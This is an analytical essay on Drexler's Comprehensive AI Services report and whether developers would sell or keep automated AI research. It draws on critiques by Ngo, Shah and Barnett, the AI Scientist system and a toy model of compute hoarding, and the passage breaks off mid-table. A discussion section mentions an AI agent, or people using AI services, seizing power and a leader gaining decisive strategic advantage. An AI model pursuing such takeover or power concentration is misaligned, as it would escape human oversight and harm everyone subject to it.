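# The assumption that automated AI research would be sold as services

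## What Drexler's report says about automated AI research and who would hold it

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could become generally capable without any one machine being able to do everything. General capability would come from a large and growing collection of AI systems, each of which performs a limited task for a client. Some of these systems would develop new ones. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets out the model in full. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his proposals for molecular nanotechnology, was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford.

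Drexler's model also bears on who would run AI systems that can carry out AI research, and whether others could use them. His text supports some parts of the common reading much better than others. On that reading, he predicted an open trade in which many firms would buy and sell automated AI research and no single developer would keep it to itself.

### The report and the idea it opposes

Drexler wrote the text as a series of Google Docs, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and released them between December 2016 and November 2018. The institute published the collection in January 2019 as a technical report of about 210 pages and forty numbered sections. He admits in the preface that his framing of the basic concepts shifted over those years and that he made only a modest effort to harmonise the terms, so sections that seem to contradict each other may simply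 have come from different discussions.

Most of the report's sections argue against the same idea, the AGI agent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the dangers at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the version Drexler disputes, this all happens inside one system, which pursues goals in the world, rewrites itself, gets better at rewriting itself and ends up far beyond human control.

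Drexler accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen but denies that it requires a self-modifying agent. He argues in section 12 that people value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. A general ability to develop new services would provide all of this, so people have no strong practical reason to build a self-modifying agent as well. He still judges in the same section that AGI will probably arrive unless someone actively prevents it, because many people want to build it and advanced AI services would make that easier.

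At a workshop in Puerto Rico that month, Drexler (2019) said in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that the "C" in CAIS replaces the "G" in AGI, meaning that many systems together cover the full range of tasks in place of one general system. He also called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so some sentences in the report may be either forecasts or recommendations.

### What counts as a service

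In section 3.2, Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client may be a person who wants a text translated or another program, since software engineers also use "client" and "server" for processes on a computer. The definition excludes the actions of an autonomous system that pursues its own purposes, because it serves nobody. Drexler thinks such a system is better described in terms of goals than services.

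Elsewhere, Drexler adds that a typical service delivers bounded results, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. His recurring example is language translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, perhaps more than any person has, but its job would still end once it had translated the text. A glossary entry edited by Sotala (2020) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines a service by these limits alone. Under that definition, even a system that learns by trial and reward counts as a service, provided its work comes in episodes that end.

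Neither version mentions payment. A program that a company uses only to adjust the settings of its other programs, and that no outsider ever sees, still counts as a service. Drexler links the word to software design, where engineers describe a component by what it does for the rest of a system and leave open how it works inside. CAIS could therefore accurately describe a world in which no firm ever sold an AI system to another.

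### From tasks to recursive improvement

In section I.3, Drexler sets out a three-step argument that AI research will automate itself. The first step is the assumption that advances in AI will let machines gradually take over and speed up all human tasks. The second is that the parts of AI research people still do are human tasks. It follows that advances in AI will let machines gradually take over and speed up those parts too.

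The logic is sound, so the conclusion depends entirely on the opening premise. Drexler presents that premise as a hypothesis and addresses it to people who already take advanced AI seriously. Someone who doubts that machines will ever have good research ideas can reject the premise and need not accept the conclusion. But the argument does rule out the view that machines will come to do every kind of human work except improving machines.

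A made-up example shows how AI research can produce tools that speed up later AI research, without any tool altering itself. Suppose that one round of research takes ten weeks: four to write and debug code, three to run and compare experiments, and three to decide what to try next. The round yields a coding system that cuts the four weeks of coding to one, so the next round takes seven weeks. That round yields a better tool for running experiments, which cuts those three weeks to one, so the round after that takes five.

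Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement, to distinguish it from self-improvement, because what improves is the stock of tools and methods. In section 10 he draws the process as a pipeline, in which research produces general components and techniques, and development combines them into working systems. The pipeline's products include systems that explore new research ideas and systems that build AI systems, and both go back in at the start. No single point in the pipeline corresponds to a "self" that does the improving. The pipeline might produce an agent, but it doesn't need one as a component.

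He supports this picture by pointing to how varied the work is. Section 1 lists training algorithms, benchmarks, network architecture search and chip design, and, on the applied side, consulting with users, prototyping, testing, monitoring and customer service. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none requires universal competence. Combining them in one autonomous system would add a difficult engineering problem and, in his view, would not improve performance.

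In the same example, as long as people need three weeks to decide what to try, no improvement elsewhere can bring a round below three weeks. Drexler therefore describes automation as approaching completeness "asymptotically", meaning that the human share shrinks but need not vanish on any particular date. His evidence from 2017 was real but narrow. Researchers had used machine learning to find better rules for training networks, discover new network building blocks and tune the settings that engineers otherwise choose by hand, but in each case people had first defined the space for the machine to search. He expected inventing new search spaces and making fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, he thought narrow automation could speed progress greatly by shortening the wait between a person's idea and a test of it.

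### Three claims inside one assumption

The argument so far doesn't establish who owns the pipeline. The popular reading adds an answer to that question, and it helps to split this reading into three named claims.

The division claim is that research automation is built from many distinct components, each with its own job. The distribution claim is that many independent organisations have the capacity for automated research. The sale claim is that organisations which run automated AI research offer it to outside firms for payment. From here on, "research service" means an offer of that kind, which is narrower than a service in Drexler's sense.

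Drexler himself distinguishes how AI systems are built from who owns them. In section 34.4, he treats organisational centralisation, tool chain integration and task architecture as distinct and only loosely connected. For example, one company could own every component, and a hundred companies could each own a single undivided system.

Drexler makes the division claim in several parts of the report. In section 3.6 he expects that services of different kinds, from theorem proving to aircraft design, "will or readily could" run on substantially distinct systems, each of which calls on narrower ones, and he repeats this expectation in sections 10, 12 and 15. The phrase "will or readily could" combines a forecast with a statement about what is merely possible, so evidence against the forecast does not refute the possibility. This distinction became important with the arrival of large language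 models, single systems that learn from vast amounts of text and then handle many kinds of task. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although large language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". Whether specialised systems outperform one general model is a separate question.

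### Why Drexler expected the capacity to spread

The distribution claim rests mainly on Drexler's heading for section 33.3: "We can expect AI R&D capacity to be distributed widely ...". Drexler is responding to a familiar thought experiment in which people confine a powerful AI to an isolated computer, the box, and try to profit from its answers without letting it out. He considers this unrealistic because the world outside the box would contain far more AI capability than the box.

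Drexler gives two reasons. Competitive work in AI takes large-scale computing resources, and the technologies and applications keep growing more diverse, across vision, speech, translation and the design of networks. This diversity makes it hard to believe that one general-purpose system will someday contain a whole world-class research process. He adds in section 33.4 that any particular system will have peers, because an AI architecture is software, and people can run many copies of it, train them on different data and give them different work.

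These are good reasons to doubt that a single system would dominate automated AI research, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a single firm would. A company could run half the world's automated AI research on hundreds of separate systems in a dozen data centres. No single system would hold a predominant share, so everything in section 33 would be true, yet the company would have as much research capacity as everyone else combined. The point about computing resources is even a reason to expect concentration, because if competitive research takes enormous computing power, organisations that cannot afford the machines will drop out and the capacity will be held by those that can.

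In section 16, Drexler also explains why AI developers do better to pool the experience of many copies of a system than to let each copy learn alone, citing the way Tesla's cars contribute driving data to a common store. With N copies, the time needed to gather a given amount of experience falls as 1/N, and so does each copy's share of the training cost. He draws no conclusion about rival firms, but his argument implies that pooling gives larger developers an advantage, which can help them grow further. Suppose one developer has a million copies in use and another has ten thousand, and each copy supplies equally useful experience. The larger developer collects in a day what takes the smaller one a hundred days. If training costs each of them $100 million, the larger pays $100 per copy and the smaller $10,000.

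Drexler himself expects automated AI research to be distributed, but he argued for this against the idea of a single confined machine. Anyone who uses the claim against the idea of a single dominant company needs further arguments.

### The warning about centralisation

Drexler discusses companies directly in section 34, where he states that research automation is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. When he wrote, many independent groups, mostly in corporations and universities, were doing state-of-the-art AI research, and he sees nothing in automation that would force this to change. But he says continued automation will likely increase the advantages of proprietary tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources.

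Drexler then goes further, saying that if progress accelerates steeply and rapidly advancing proprietary tools drive the acceleration, wide gaps could open between competing groups, "effectively centralizing strong capabilities in a leader". In section 31.2 he similarly says that applying AI to AI research could open a large gap between the first and second contenders in a development race, and that this gap could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

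Another example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Two laboratories start level, but one has tools that double its pace of research, and each year's work yields new tools that double the pace again. Measured in years of research at the ordinary pace, it does two years' worth in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, for a total of fourteen. A rival without the tools does three in the same period and falls further behind every year. If the rival can buy each set of tools one year after the leader gets it, it does one, two and four years' worth, for a total of seven, and stays about a year behind the leader.

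The word "proprietary" is therefore important to Drexler's warning, because the danger he describes arises when a leader keeps its best research tools to itself, but shrinks if the leader sells them promptly. If he believed that leaders would sell, section 34 was the obvious place to reassure readers by saying so, but he does not. He is also neutral on policy. He says centralisation might make control easier, while dividing complementary capabilities among organisations might give each some insight into the others and some dependence on them.

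Section 34 seems to add a serious exception to section 33 rather than retract it. Drexler says we can expect wide distribution, but that strong centralisation could happen under stated conditions. He gives no probability for either outcome. In section 31 he also says that strategic dominance depends on the path taken and perhaps on choice. Judging whether the conditions for centralisation hold today requires evidence from the years since the report.

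### Where the claim about sale comes from

In section I.4, Drexler observes that cloud computing providers "now actively promote the concept of 'AI as a service' to other corporations". In the next paragraph, he says that one can think of research automation itself as a set of services. A reader who combines the two statements might infer that, because companies sell AI services and AI research is becoming an AI service, companies will sell AI research.

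The inference uses "service" in two senses. The sentence about cloud computing uses it to mean a product with customers, while the sentence about research uses it as section 3.2 does, to mean a task done for a client, which may be another program. So the fact that cloud computing is sold to customers doesn't show that automated research would be.

The wording of the rest of Drexler's text supports the same reading. Across the introduction, the overview and sections 1 to 37, the word "market" appears in only two places, neither of which concerns selling AI research. One is a remark that fast decisions are an advantage "in both markets and battlefields", and the other is a worry that developers might build seductive systems to gain market share. "Proprietary" occurs only in section 34, where it refers to a source of advantage for whoever owns the tools.

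The word "competition" appears often in Drexler's report, but the competitors are usually AI systems. Drexler wants some systems to propose plans and others to criticise them, has attacking and defending teams test security measures, and describes versions of a program under development as rivals for the developer's approval. He occasionally means commercial rivalry, as in section 25.7, where he supposes that developers compete for demand and fears that the most appealing advice will beat the most truthful. This is a kind of market, but for advice to users rather than for AI research.

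In Drexler's report, "provider" almost always means a piece of software. He asks, for example, whether service providers behave like rational agents and whether they would waste effort on extending their own abilities. Business readers may think the report is describing an industry, because to them a service provider is a company. An exception is a table of the people and institutions involved in biomedical research, which includes health service providers.

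A few other passages are consistent with a trade in AI research, though Drexler doesn't claim in them that it would be sold. He writes in section 12.3 that what matters in practice is the quality of AI services and the ease or difficulty of acquiring them, but a firm can acquire a service by buying it or by building it. In his conclusions, he mentions new services that respond to human demand.

The claim is also in some tension with the expectation that the capacity for automated AI research will be widely distributed. If many organisations already have that capacity, few of them need to buy it, except to save money or trouble. If only one developer has it, everyone else would like to buy it, but that developer has the most to lose by selling. Wide distribution and sale could easily occur without each other, although the popular reading treats them as going together.

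On this evidence, the division claim is plainly Drexler's, the distribution claim is his with a serious qualification, and the sale claim comes almost wholly from his readers. The order of the report may have helped the sale claim spread. In *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, a summary for the Alignment Forum, Shah says he concentrated on the earlier chapters because he found them more important for understanding the core model, and he describes the later ones as speculation about details and strategy. That is a fair choice for explaining CAIS, but the remark about cloud companies is near the front of the report and the warning about proprietary tools is near the back, so readers who share his priorities will see the remark and may never reach the warning. The short reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site, describes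 services as systems with an expanding set of capabilities, without mentioning trade.

### Three hypothetical cases

Simple cases show most clearly how the claims differ, and they also introduce the three main ways a company can use or release an AI model. In each case the company is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general models of its time.

A developer could build a thousand specialised services for AI research and run them all for its own staff, without showing them to anyone else. One might write training code, another design benchmarks, and a third look for errors in data. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own systems for its own work, either before release or without any release. The division claim holds here. Every system meets Drexler's definition of a service, with the developer's employees and its other programs as clients,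 and the resulting improvement is recursive in his sense. Yet one organisation holds all the systems and sells none of them. This arrangement is fully consistent with CAIS, but the popular reading of CAIS says we should not expect it.

In another case, the developer has a single general model that can do all of this research work and rents it to anyone who pays. A customer's program sends requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface). The model runs on machines the developer controls, and the customer receives its answers but never the model itself. The sale claim is true here if the developer allows customers to use the model for AI research. The division claim is harder to defend, because Drexler expected substantially distinct systems behind the different functions, and here one system performs them all. One could reply that each request is still a bounded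 task for a client, so the customer still receives a service. Drexler's habit of describing functions apart from their implementation gives that reply some support.

The rented model also exposes an ambiguity in the distribution claim about whether using the capacity counts as holding it. Everybody uses the capacity, but the developer can raise the price, change the model, monitor requests or cut a customer off. It seems best to count an organisation as a holder only if it can keep running the research automation without another firm's permission. By that test, the developer is the only holder in this case, even though many customers rent access.

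In the final case, the developer publishes its general model as open weights. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. If the download is free and the licence allows research, the distribution claim is true, though, as Drexler mentions, a holder still needs enough computing power to do competitive work. The developer has sold nothing. Other companies may charge for running the model on their hardware, but their customers are paying for convenience, because they could download the same model for free. The case leaves division open, since users might run the model as it is or turn it into a thousand specialised descendants. The second outcome would look rather like the world Drexler had in mind.

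### What would confirm or refute each claim

The cases suggest what to look for in practice. The observations in the table are specific to automated AI research. A thriving trade in translation or customer support would be little evidence for or against any of the claims.

| Claim | An observation that would confirm it | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Division: research automation consists of distinct components | Leading laboratories automate research with many separately built systems, and can replace one without retraining the others | One general model does most of the research tasks, and a new version of it improves them all together |
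| Distribution: many organisations hold the capacity | Many independent organisations run research automation close to the best, on terms that no rival can revoke | One developer, or a very few, can automate research work that nobody else can, and the gap lasts or widens |
| Sale: holders offer the capacity to other firms | Developers sell outsiders the research automation that they use themselves, and allow its use for AI research | Developers keep their best research automation for internal use, or sell it only in weaker form or with a ban on building rival AI |

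The table doesn't settle one borderline case for the division claim. A laboratory might run a thousand copies of one general model and give each a different job, with one copy writing code while others check it. The copies would divide the work but have the same abilities, so any copy could take over another's job. This arrangement fits Drexler's definition of a service but not his forecast of distinct systems, and a fair verdict would have to report both facts.

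Evidence on distribution is the hardest to get, because outsiders cannot see what a developer uses internally unless the developer discloses it. The products a developer sells show only the minimum it can do. Two companies whose public models look equally good may run very different systems for their own researchers, and counting public models would not reveal the difference.

Whether research automation is sold is a matter of degree. A developer may sell it after using the same tools privately for some months, which an observer could describe as either selling or keeping them. The length of the delay and the speed of progress during it matter more than the label. In the invented race above, a one-year delay left the buyer with half the leader's accumulated research after three years, although the buyer was only about a year behind. If the tools doubled the pace of research every three months,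 a one-year delay would cover four doublings, and the buyer would be working at a sixteenth of the leader's pace.

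## Specialised services or one general model

The number of firms that could sell automated AI research depends partly on how developers build it. If the work needs hundreds of separate systems, a small company could build and sell the best tool for finding errors in training data. If one general model does nearly all of it, a seller needs access to such a model, and few organisations can afford to train one. Drexler's claim that the work would be divided among specialised services therefore affects how plausible it is that the work would be sold, although he made the claim for a different purpose.

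### Why Drexler expected specialised systems

In section 8 of his report, Drexler argues that optimising a system for a task makes it narrower. A racing car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Suppose that engineers tune an AI translation system for quality while penalising it for the memory and computing time it uses. Any part of the network that helps only with steering a car uses resources without improving the translations, so the tuning tends to remove it, and stronger optimisation leaves less off-task ability.

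Drexler's argument for specialised services requires a fixed task and a real penalty for spare capacity. He adds that designers can set this penalty above the market price of computing to keep a system narrow. But if they have to do so, commercial pressure alone would not have produced the specialised system. His argument also concerns the finished product and leaves open how best to develop it. A company could train a broad model first, then trim it for each job.

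In Section 38, Drexler also argues from the benefits of dividing labour, citing Adam Smith's observation about pin-making. He points out that a company would gain little by merging the daily work of its chemists with that of its financial managers. Neither group needs much of the other's knowledge, so different people can learn the two subjects in parallel. He expects similar considerations to apply to machines, and calls generality "a challenge, not a default".

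Drexler's most striking example is a 2017 translation system with a design called a mixture of experts. One component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. Nobody assigned these networks their specialities; during training, each came to handle particular features of grammar or meaning. Drexler takes this as evidence that specialisation helps even in a task that looks indivisible. But the example doesn't support the idea of a trade in specialised parts, because the small networks learned together inside one model. No outside firm could have sold the developer a better one, since nobody had defined in advance what any of them was supposed to do.

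Pooled experience (section 16) also favours having few suppliers. A developer with many copies in use learns faster and needs less human help per copy. When one copy encounters a situation it can't handle, a person supplies the answer once and every copy receives the correction. Drexler reasons that if a developer with N copies fixes each new error promptly, the chance that any particular copy encounters a given error is at most 1/N. That limit is 1 in 10,000 for a developer with 10,000 copies, but 1 in 100 for a newcomer with 100. Customers would presumably prefer the more reliable product, so even if AI research split into a hundred specialised tasks, each task might end up with only one or two suppliers.

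### Whether separate services could compete

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that collections of services would remain competitive. He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything. His objection was about what happens after that. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

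The number of suppliers depends on how difficult it is to combine weak services. Ngo illustrates the difficulty with his own essay. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the prose. Choosing the next experiment in AI research looks similar, since a good choice may depend on an oddity that a researcher noticed while debugging the last one.

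Ngo argues that even if advanced systems have parts, people can't specify the parts and their connections without a serious loss of performance, because learned structures already beat human-designed ones on simpler tasks. If he is right, components would be hard to sell, since a firm can hardly order one unless someone can state what it does and how it connects to the rest. He adds that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If AI services also need similar faculties, it would probably be cheaper to combine the services in one system that learns new tasks quickly than to rebuild those faculties for each one.

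Shah came to a similar view from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems that engineers had assembled from separate parts had lost out to systems trained end to end, where one network learns the whole path from raw input to final output. He expected the same to happen with most tasks, given enough data, computing power and model size. He agreed with Drexler that structured systems would come first, because they need less computing power, and would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

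Drexler answered by email, and Shah published parts of the exchange with his permission. Drexler thought that a single system looks simpler only because its mechanism is hidden. Whatever connects the skills inside it could connect separate services just as well, and engineers could jointly tune services that often worked together. He also thought that end-to-end training had done well because the systems were narrow. A translator has one kind of input and one kind of output, but a system that drives, converses and does AI research has many, so there is no single path to train. Finally, he expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, which he attributed to the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that human limitations were the cause, but said he didn't know how to argue for this.

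Drexler's reply is more convincing for chemistry and Greek than for the tasks that make up AI research. Writing training code, interpreting results and proposing experiments draw on much the same knowledge, so we should expect more links between them than between chemistry and Greek. They are good candidates for a single model even if Drexler is right about human knowledge as a whole.

Two years later, Shah suggested that both sides could be right at different times. In his view, an integrated system does better at a task once data, computing power and model size pass some threshold, and harder tasks have higher thresholds. In any given period, structured combinations of services would perform the most complex tasks that machines can manage. Integrated systems would later take over those tasks, while people tried structured combinations on harder ones. If so, specialist suppliers would always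 have some business, but they couldn't expect to keep any particular line of it for long. AI research is a difficult task, so combinations of services might last longer there than in translation.

### One expensive model, many cheap adaptations

More than four years after Drexler's report, Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, argued that it had missed the importance of foundation models. A foundation model is a general model trained once, at great cost, on a broad range of data. Developers can then adapt it to a particular task by fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on examples of that task.

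Barnett gives a hypothetical example. If each task needs its own system and each system costs $1 trillion, automating ten tasks costs $10 trillion. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten together cost $1.009 trillion. Training a separate model for every task made some sense when training budgets were tiny, as they mostly were in 2018, but it becomes extremely wasteful when each model needs an enormous amount of computation.

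He concludes that AI development must be highly concentrated, because few firms can pay the fixed cost and he thinks a developer a hundred times behind the leader would have practically no market share. He still expects specialised products, because general models are more expensive to run. A firm that needs only translation will compress its adapted model until it does that one job cheaply. Drexler's point about the cost of off-task ability therefore still holds, but it applies to what developers do after the expensive training.

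Barnett's estimate of market share is the weakest step in his argument. He gives no data for it, and customers with easy tasks may be content with a cheap model far behind the best. The estimate is more plausible for AI research, where a buyer who hopes to compete with the leaders needs tools about as good as theirs.

He also notes that training every system from scratch is only the impression he got from CAIS, and that Drexler may not have intended it. The report is more flexible than that. Drexler mentions in section 7 that extracting skills from a trained system can be easier than learning them afresh, and in section 39 he suggests finding an existing network close to a new task and fine-tuning it. He did not foresee how much of the total cost a single round of general training would account for.

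### What Drexler kept and what he changed

In his own update four years later, Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that a single general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He now thought that generality makes specialisation easier, because a developer can fit a general model to a narrow role by fine-tuning it or simply by prompting it. He conceded that language models significantly weaken his argument that one broadly capable system would be more complex than a set of services, though they do not decisively refute it. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

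He still thought people would mostly use AI as services. Models adapted to a task performed better and cost less, and developers were already linking language models to one another and to other tools. He thought the best general-purpose language systems would very likely use several models, even for tasks involving only language.

Drexler's brief comment on section 16 may be his most important one for the number of suppliers. He observes that foundation models with fine-tuning illustrate an even broader form of pooled learning. In the original example, a carmaker pooled driving experience to improve driving. Training a foundation model on one subject can help with many others, so a large developer's advantage is no longer confined to one line of business. Drexler does not draw this conclusion. His update skips sections 26 to 37, which include the passages on wide distribution and centralisation,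 so he revised his account of how services work without returning to who would own them.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, an automated research system, is a practical test of how far research automation divides into specialised parts. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built it with researchers at several universities. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which produces complete papers about machine learning.

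People first give the system a template, which is working code for a small experiment, such as training a little language model on Shakespeare's works. A general language model proposes research ideas, rates their interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to discard ideas too close to existing work. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a general language model, then plans the experiments and changes the code. If a run fails, Aider gets the error message and can try again up to four times. It takes notes on each result before planning the next experiment, for up to five rounds. Aider also writes the paper, section by section, from its notes and figures. Finally, an automated reviewer built on OpenAI's general model GPT-4o scores the paper using a leading conference's guidelines.

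Each of these stages is a service in Drexler's sense, with a bounded task and another program as its client. But the stages differ mainly in their instructions and tools, while the underlying ability comes from general models. The same tool, Aider, writes the code, the notes and the paper. Lu and colleagues say that Aider's reliability, together with their own additions, made it possible to automate the whole process for the first time. With the best models then available, Aider could solve 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software issues. The pipeline became feasible partly because other companies had improved their general models.

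The system produced papers for less than $15 each and could generate hundreds in a week. Lu and colleagues describe the papers as interesting and of medium quality. Some scored above the acceptance threshold of a top conference, but the scores came from the automated reviewer. On 500 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), that reviewer was about as accurate as human reviewers, with a balanced accuracy of 65% against their 66%. But it accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, against 17% for people, so its approval is weaker evidence of quality than a human reviewer's. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment, found mixed results and notes that the people who reviewed the system most enthusiastically had relied on Sakana's own information without testing it.

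*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of the system, which no longer needs templates. A manager program takes each project from a working prototype through tuning and the main experiments to ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to find out which ones matter. The 2024 version ran its experiments in a single line, each building on the last. The new version organises them as a tree, in which a language model writes several variants of an experiment, the system runs them in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising to develop further. A model that can read images checks the charts, and the system sends variants back for debugging if they crash or if their charts have missing legends or unclear labels.

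For the writing, the team replaced Aider's gradual drafting with a single draft and a separate revision by a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1. The developers could change one stage without rebuilding the whole system, which is the kind of modularity Drexler expected. But o1 was another general model, made by OpenAI rather than Sakana.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. One received an average score of 6.33, roughly in the top 45% of submissions, and would have passed peer review if people had written it. The paper tested whether a certain penalty during training helps networks combine things they have learned, and found no significant benefit and occasional harm. The reviewers appreciated that it reported a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the method should have worked. Yamada and colleagues also found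 inaccurate figure captions and a possible overlap in the data. They report that reviewers considered the paper sound for a workshop but thought it needed broader experiments to meet the standard of the main conference.

One success in three at a workshop shows that the stages work together well enough to produce a passable small study, but it is hardly evidence that the system could help a frontier developer train a better model. *AutoSOTA* (2026), which presents a system for improving on the best published results, argues that broad systems like the AI Scientist often concentrate on ideas and manuscripts and lack the sustained, reliable experimental work needed to beat strong competitors. Its developers have a reason to stress this weakness, since their own system is meant to remedy it, but the small experiments in the 2024 version of the AI Scientist fit the description.

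### How many firms could sell

Many organisations could combine general models into a research process. Sakana had raised $200 million, according to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*. That is a lot for a start-up, but Sakana did not have to pay to train GPT-4o or o1. It also published the code of both versions of the AI Scientist, so others can build on it. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares the two versions with three other automated research systems. One works in repeated cycles, another starts from data, and the third divides the work among several agents.

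All these builders need a capable general model, but not necessarily from one particular supplier. Aider can in principle run on any language model, so a pipeline's owner can switch if one developer raises its prices. Switching doesn't help if every developer of a good enough model refuses to sell access. A pipeline that rents o1 is not independent capacity, because its owner needs another firm's permission to keep running it. It would be independent if it ran on an open-weights model that was good enough for the work.

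Firms that sell only the pipeline also have little protection from competition. Rivals can copy published code, and the developer of the general model can build its own pipeline with first access to its next model. If Shah is right about integrated systems, that next model may also do some of the pipeline's work itself. A specialist could still keep customers through private data, unusual equipment or expert checking of results, but it would still need the model.

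Suppose four developers make general models good enough for serious AI research, and two hundred firms sell research services built on them. A buyer would see a crowded market. But if all four developers stopped allowing that use, the firms could offer only what open-weight models can do.

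## Whether a developer gains more by selling research capability or keeping it

If a few companies control the general models that automated AI research needs, outsiders can buy automated research only if those companies gain by selling it. The incentive objection to assuming they would sell is that they would gain more by keeping it for themselves, and that the difference would grow as their models got better at research.

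### The four premises

The objection starts from the premises that computing power is scarce and that serving customers uses it. In any given month, a developer has a limited number of chips and can't quickly get more. A company that sells a word processor can sell another copy at almost no cost. A developer that rents out a general model also keeps the model, but every answer occupies chips that could have run the developer's own experiments.

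The objection also assumes that automation makes the developer's own use of its chips more valuable. When people do the research, extra chips are useful only if somebody has time to think of an experiment and study the result. If a model can do the researcher's job, extra chips can supply that labour too. Finally, the objection assumes that some customers are or may become rivals, so selling to them can help them catch up.

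Scarcity and the value of using a research capability itself give a developer a reason to sell less of it to everyone. This is withholding for cost, and it could happen even without rivals. Hoarding means keeping the capability from outsiders to preserve an advantage, and only worry about rivals gives a developer a reason to do it. A developer that hoards may turn away even the highest bidder, while one that withholds for cost still serves any customer who pays enough.

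### Who makes the argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in debates about AI safety, came close to the objection in 2019, in a discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler's report. Drexler saw no strong practical reason to build a self-modifying agent. Dai asked whether the chance to take over the world before anyone had prepared a defence would not be reason enough for many people. Shah replied that Drexler would probably say such an agent could not win, because it would not be much more capable than the services around it. But Shah conceded that somebody might try to seize power with the services alone, and might succeed.

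Dai addresses Drexler directly and adds a motive that Drexler's account of practical value leaves out, the wish to get ahead of everyone else. But he was not making the incentive objection. He seems to have assumed that AI services would be for hire, since one of the routes to an agent that he imagined was to hire them to design it. Another participant in the discussion presumed that services open to the public would be too weak for this. That participant thought Drexler expected senior decision-makers to restrict access to the most powerful planning services, which would mean withholding them for safety rather than for profit.

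Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, make a much fuller commercial argument for keeping research capability. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. They point out that AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that went from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could speed up its progress so much that income from licences "may quickly pale in comparison". They also think the first company to reach AGI might gain a lead that nobody could close, which would make it sensible for a leader to limit competitors' access to its best systems.

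They describe this race as "winner takes all", a phrase that covers two contests. One is for a large market, which a leader can capture by serving many users cheaply. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. A company can win this contest only by selling. The other is the race to AGI, which a company might win without selling anything. Only the race to AGI supports the objection.

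They don't mention Drexler when they discuss incentives, and their reasoning doesn't depend on computing power being scarce. If it weren't scarce, however, a developer could run its millions of automated researchers and still serve every customer, so worry about rivals would be the only reason against selling.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as envisioning data centres of automated researchers that improve their own algorithms until they can solve robotics, drone warfare and everything else. If that happened, a developer's own use of its chips would be immensely valuable, but it might still sell the use of some of them.

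Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, seems to hold a similar view of its own business. In October 2026 it published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also sells access to its models on an enormous scale, so a developer can evidently believe in the value of automated research and still have customers.

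### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how the premises interact. All its numbers are invented, and the pattern of the results matters more than their size.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power for the coming year. It can earn 10 by selling a unit, or use the unit for its own research. It does the most promising projects first, so each further unit it uses for research adds less than the one before, and the r-th is worth 20 − 0.2r. The tenth unit is worth 18, the fiftieth 10 and the hundredth nothing.

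The developer should keep units for research as long as the next one is worth more than the 10 a customer would pay. Setting 20 − 0.2r equal to 10 gives r = 50, so it keeps 50 units and sells 50. Its sales bring in 500 and its research is worth about 750, for a total of about 1,250. Selling everything would yield 1,000, and keeping everything would yield about the same.

Now suppose some customers are rivals, and each sale reduces the value of the developer's lead by an average of 4. A sale is then worth only 6. Setting 20 − 0.2r equal to 6 gives r = 70, so sales fall to 30.

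Automation then makes research twice as valuable, so the r-th unit is worth 40 − 0.4r. Setting this equal to 6 gives r = 85, so the developer sells only 15.

The model so far leaves out what the developer does with its sales revenue. If the revenue from each unit sold also pays for future computing power worth 5, a sale is worth 10 − 4 + 5 = 11. Setting 40 − 0.4r equal to 11 gives r = 72.5, and sales recover to 27.5.

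| What the developer takes into account | Value of a sale | Value of the r-th research unit | Units kept | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
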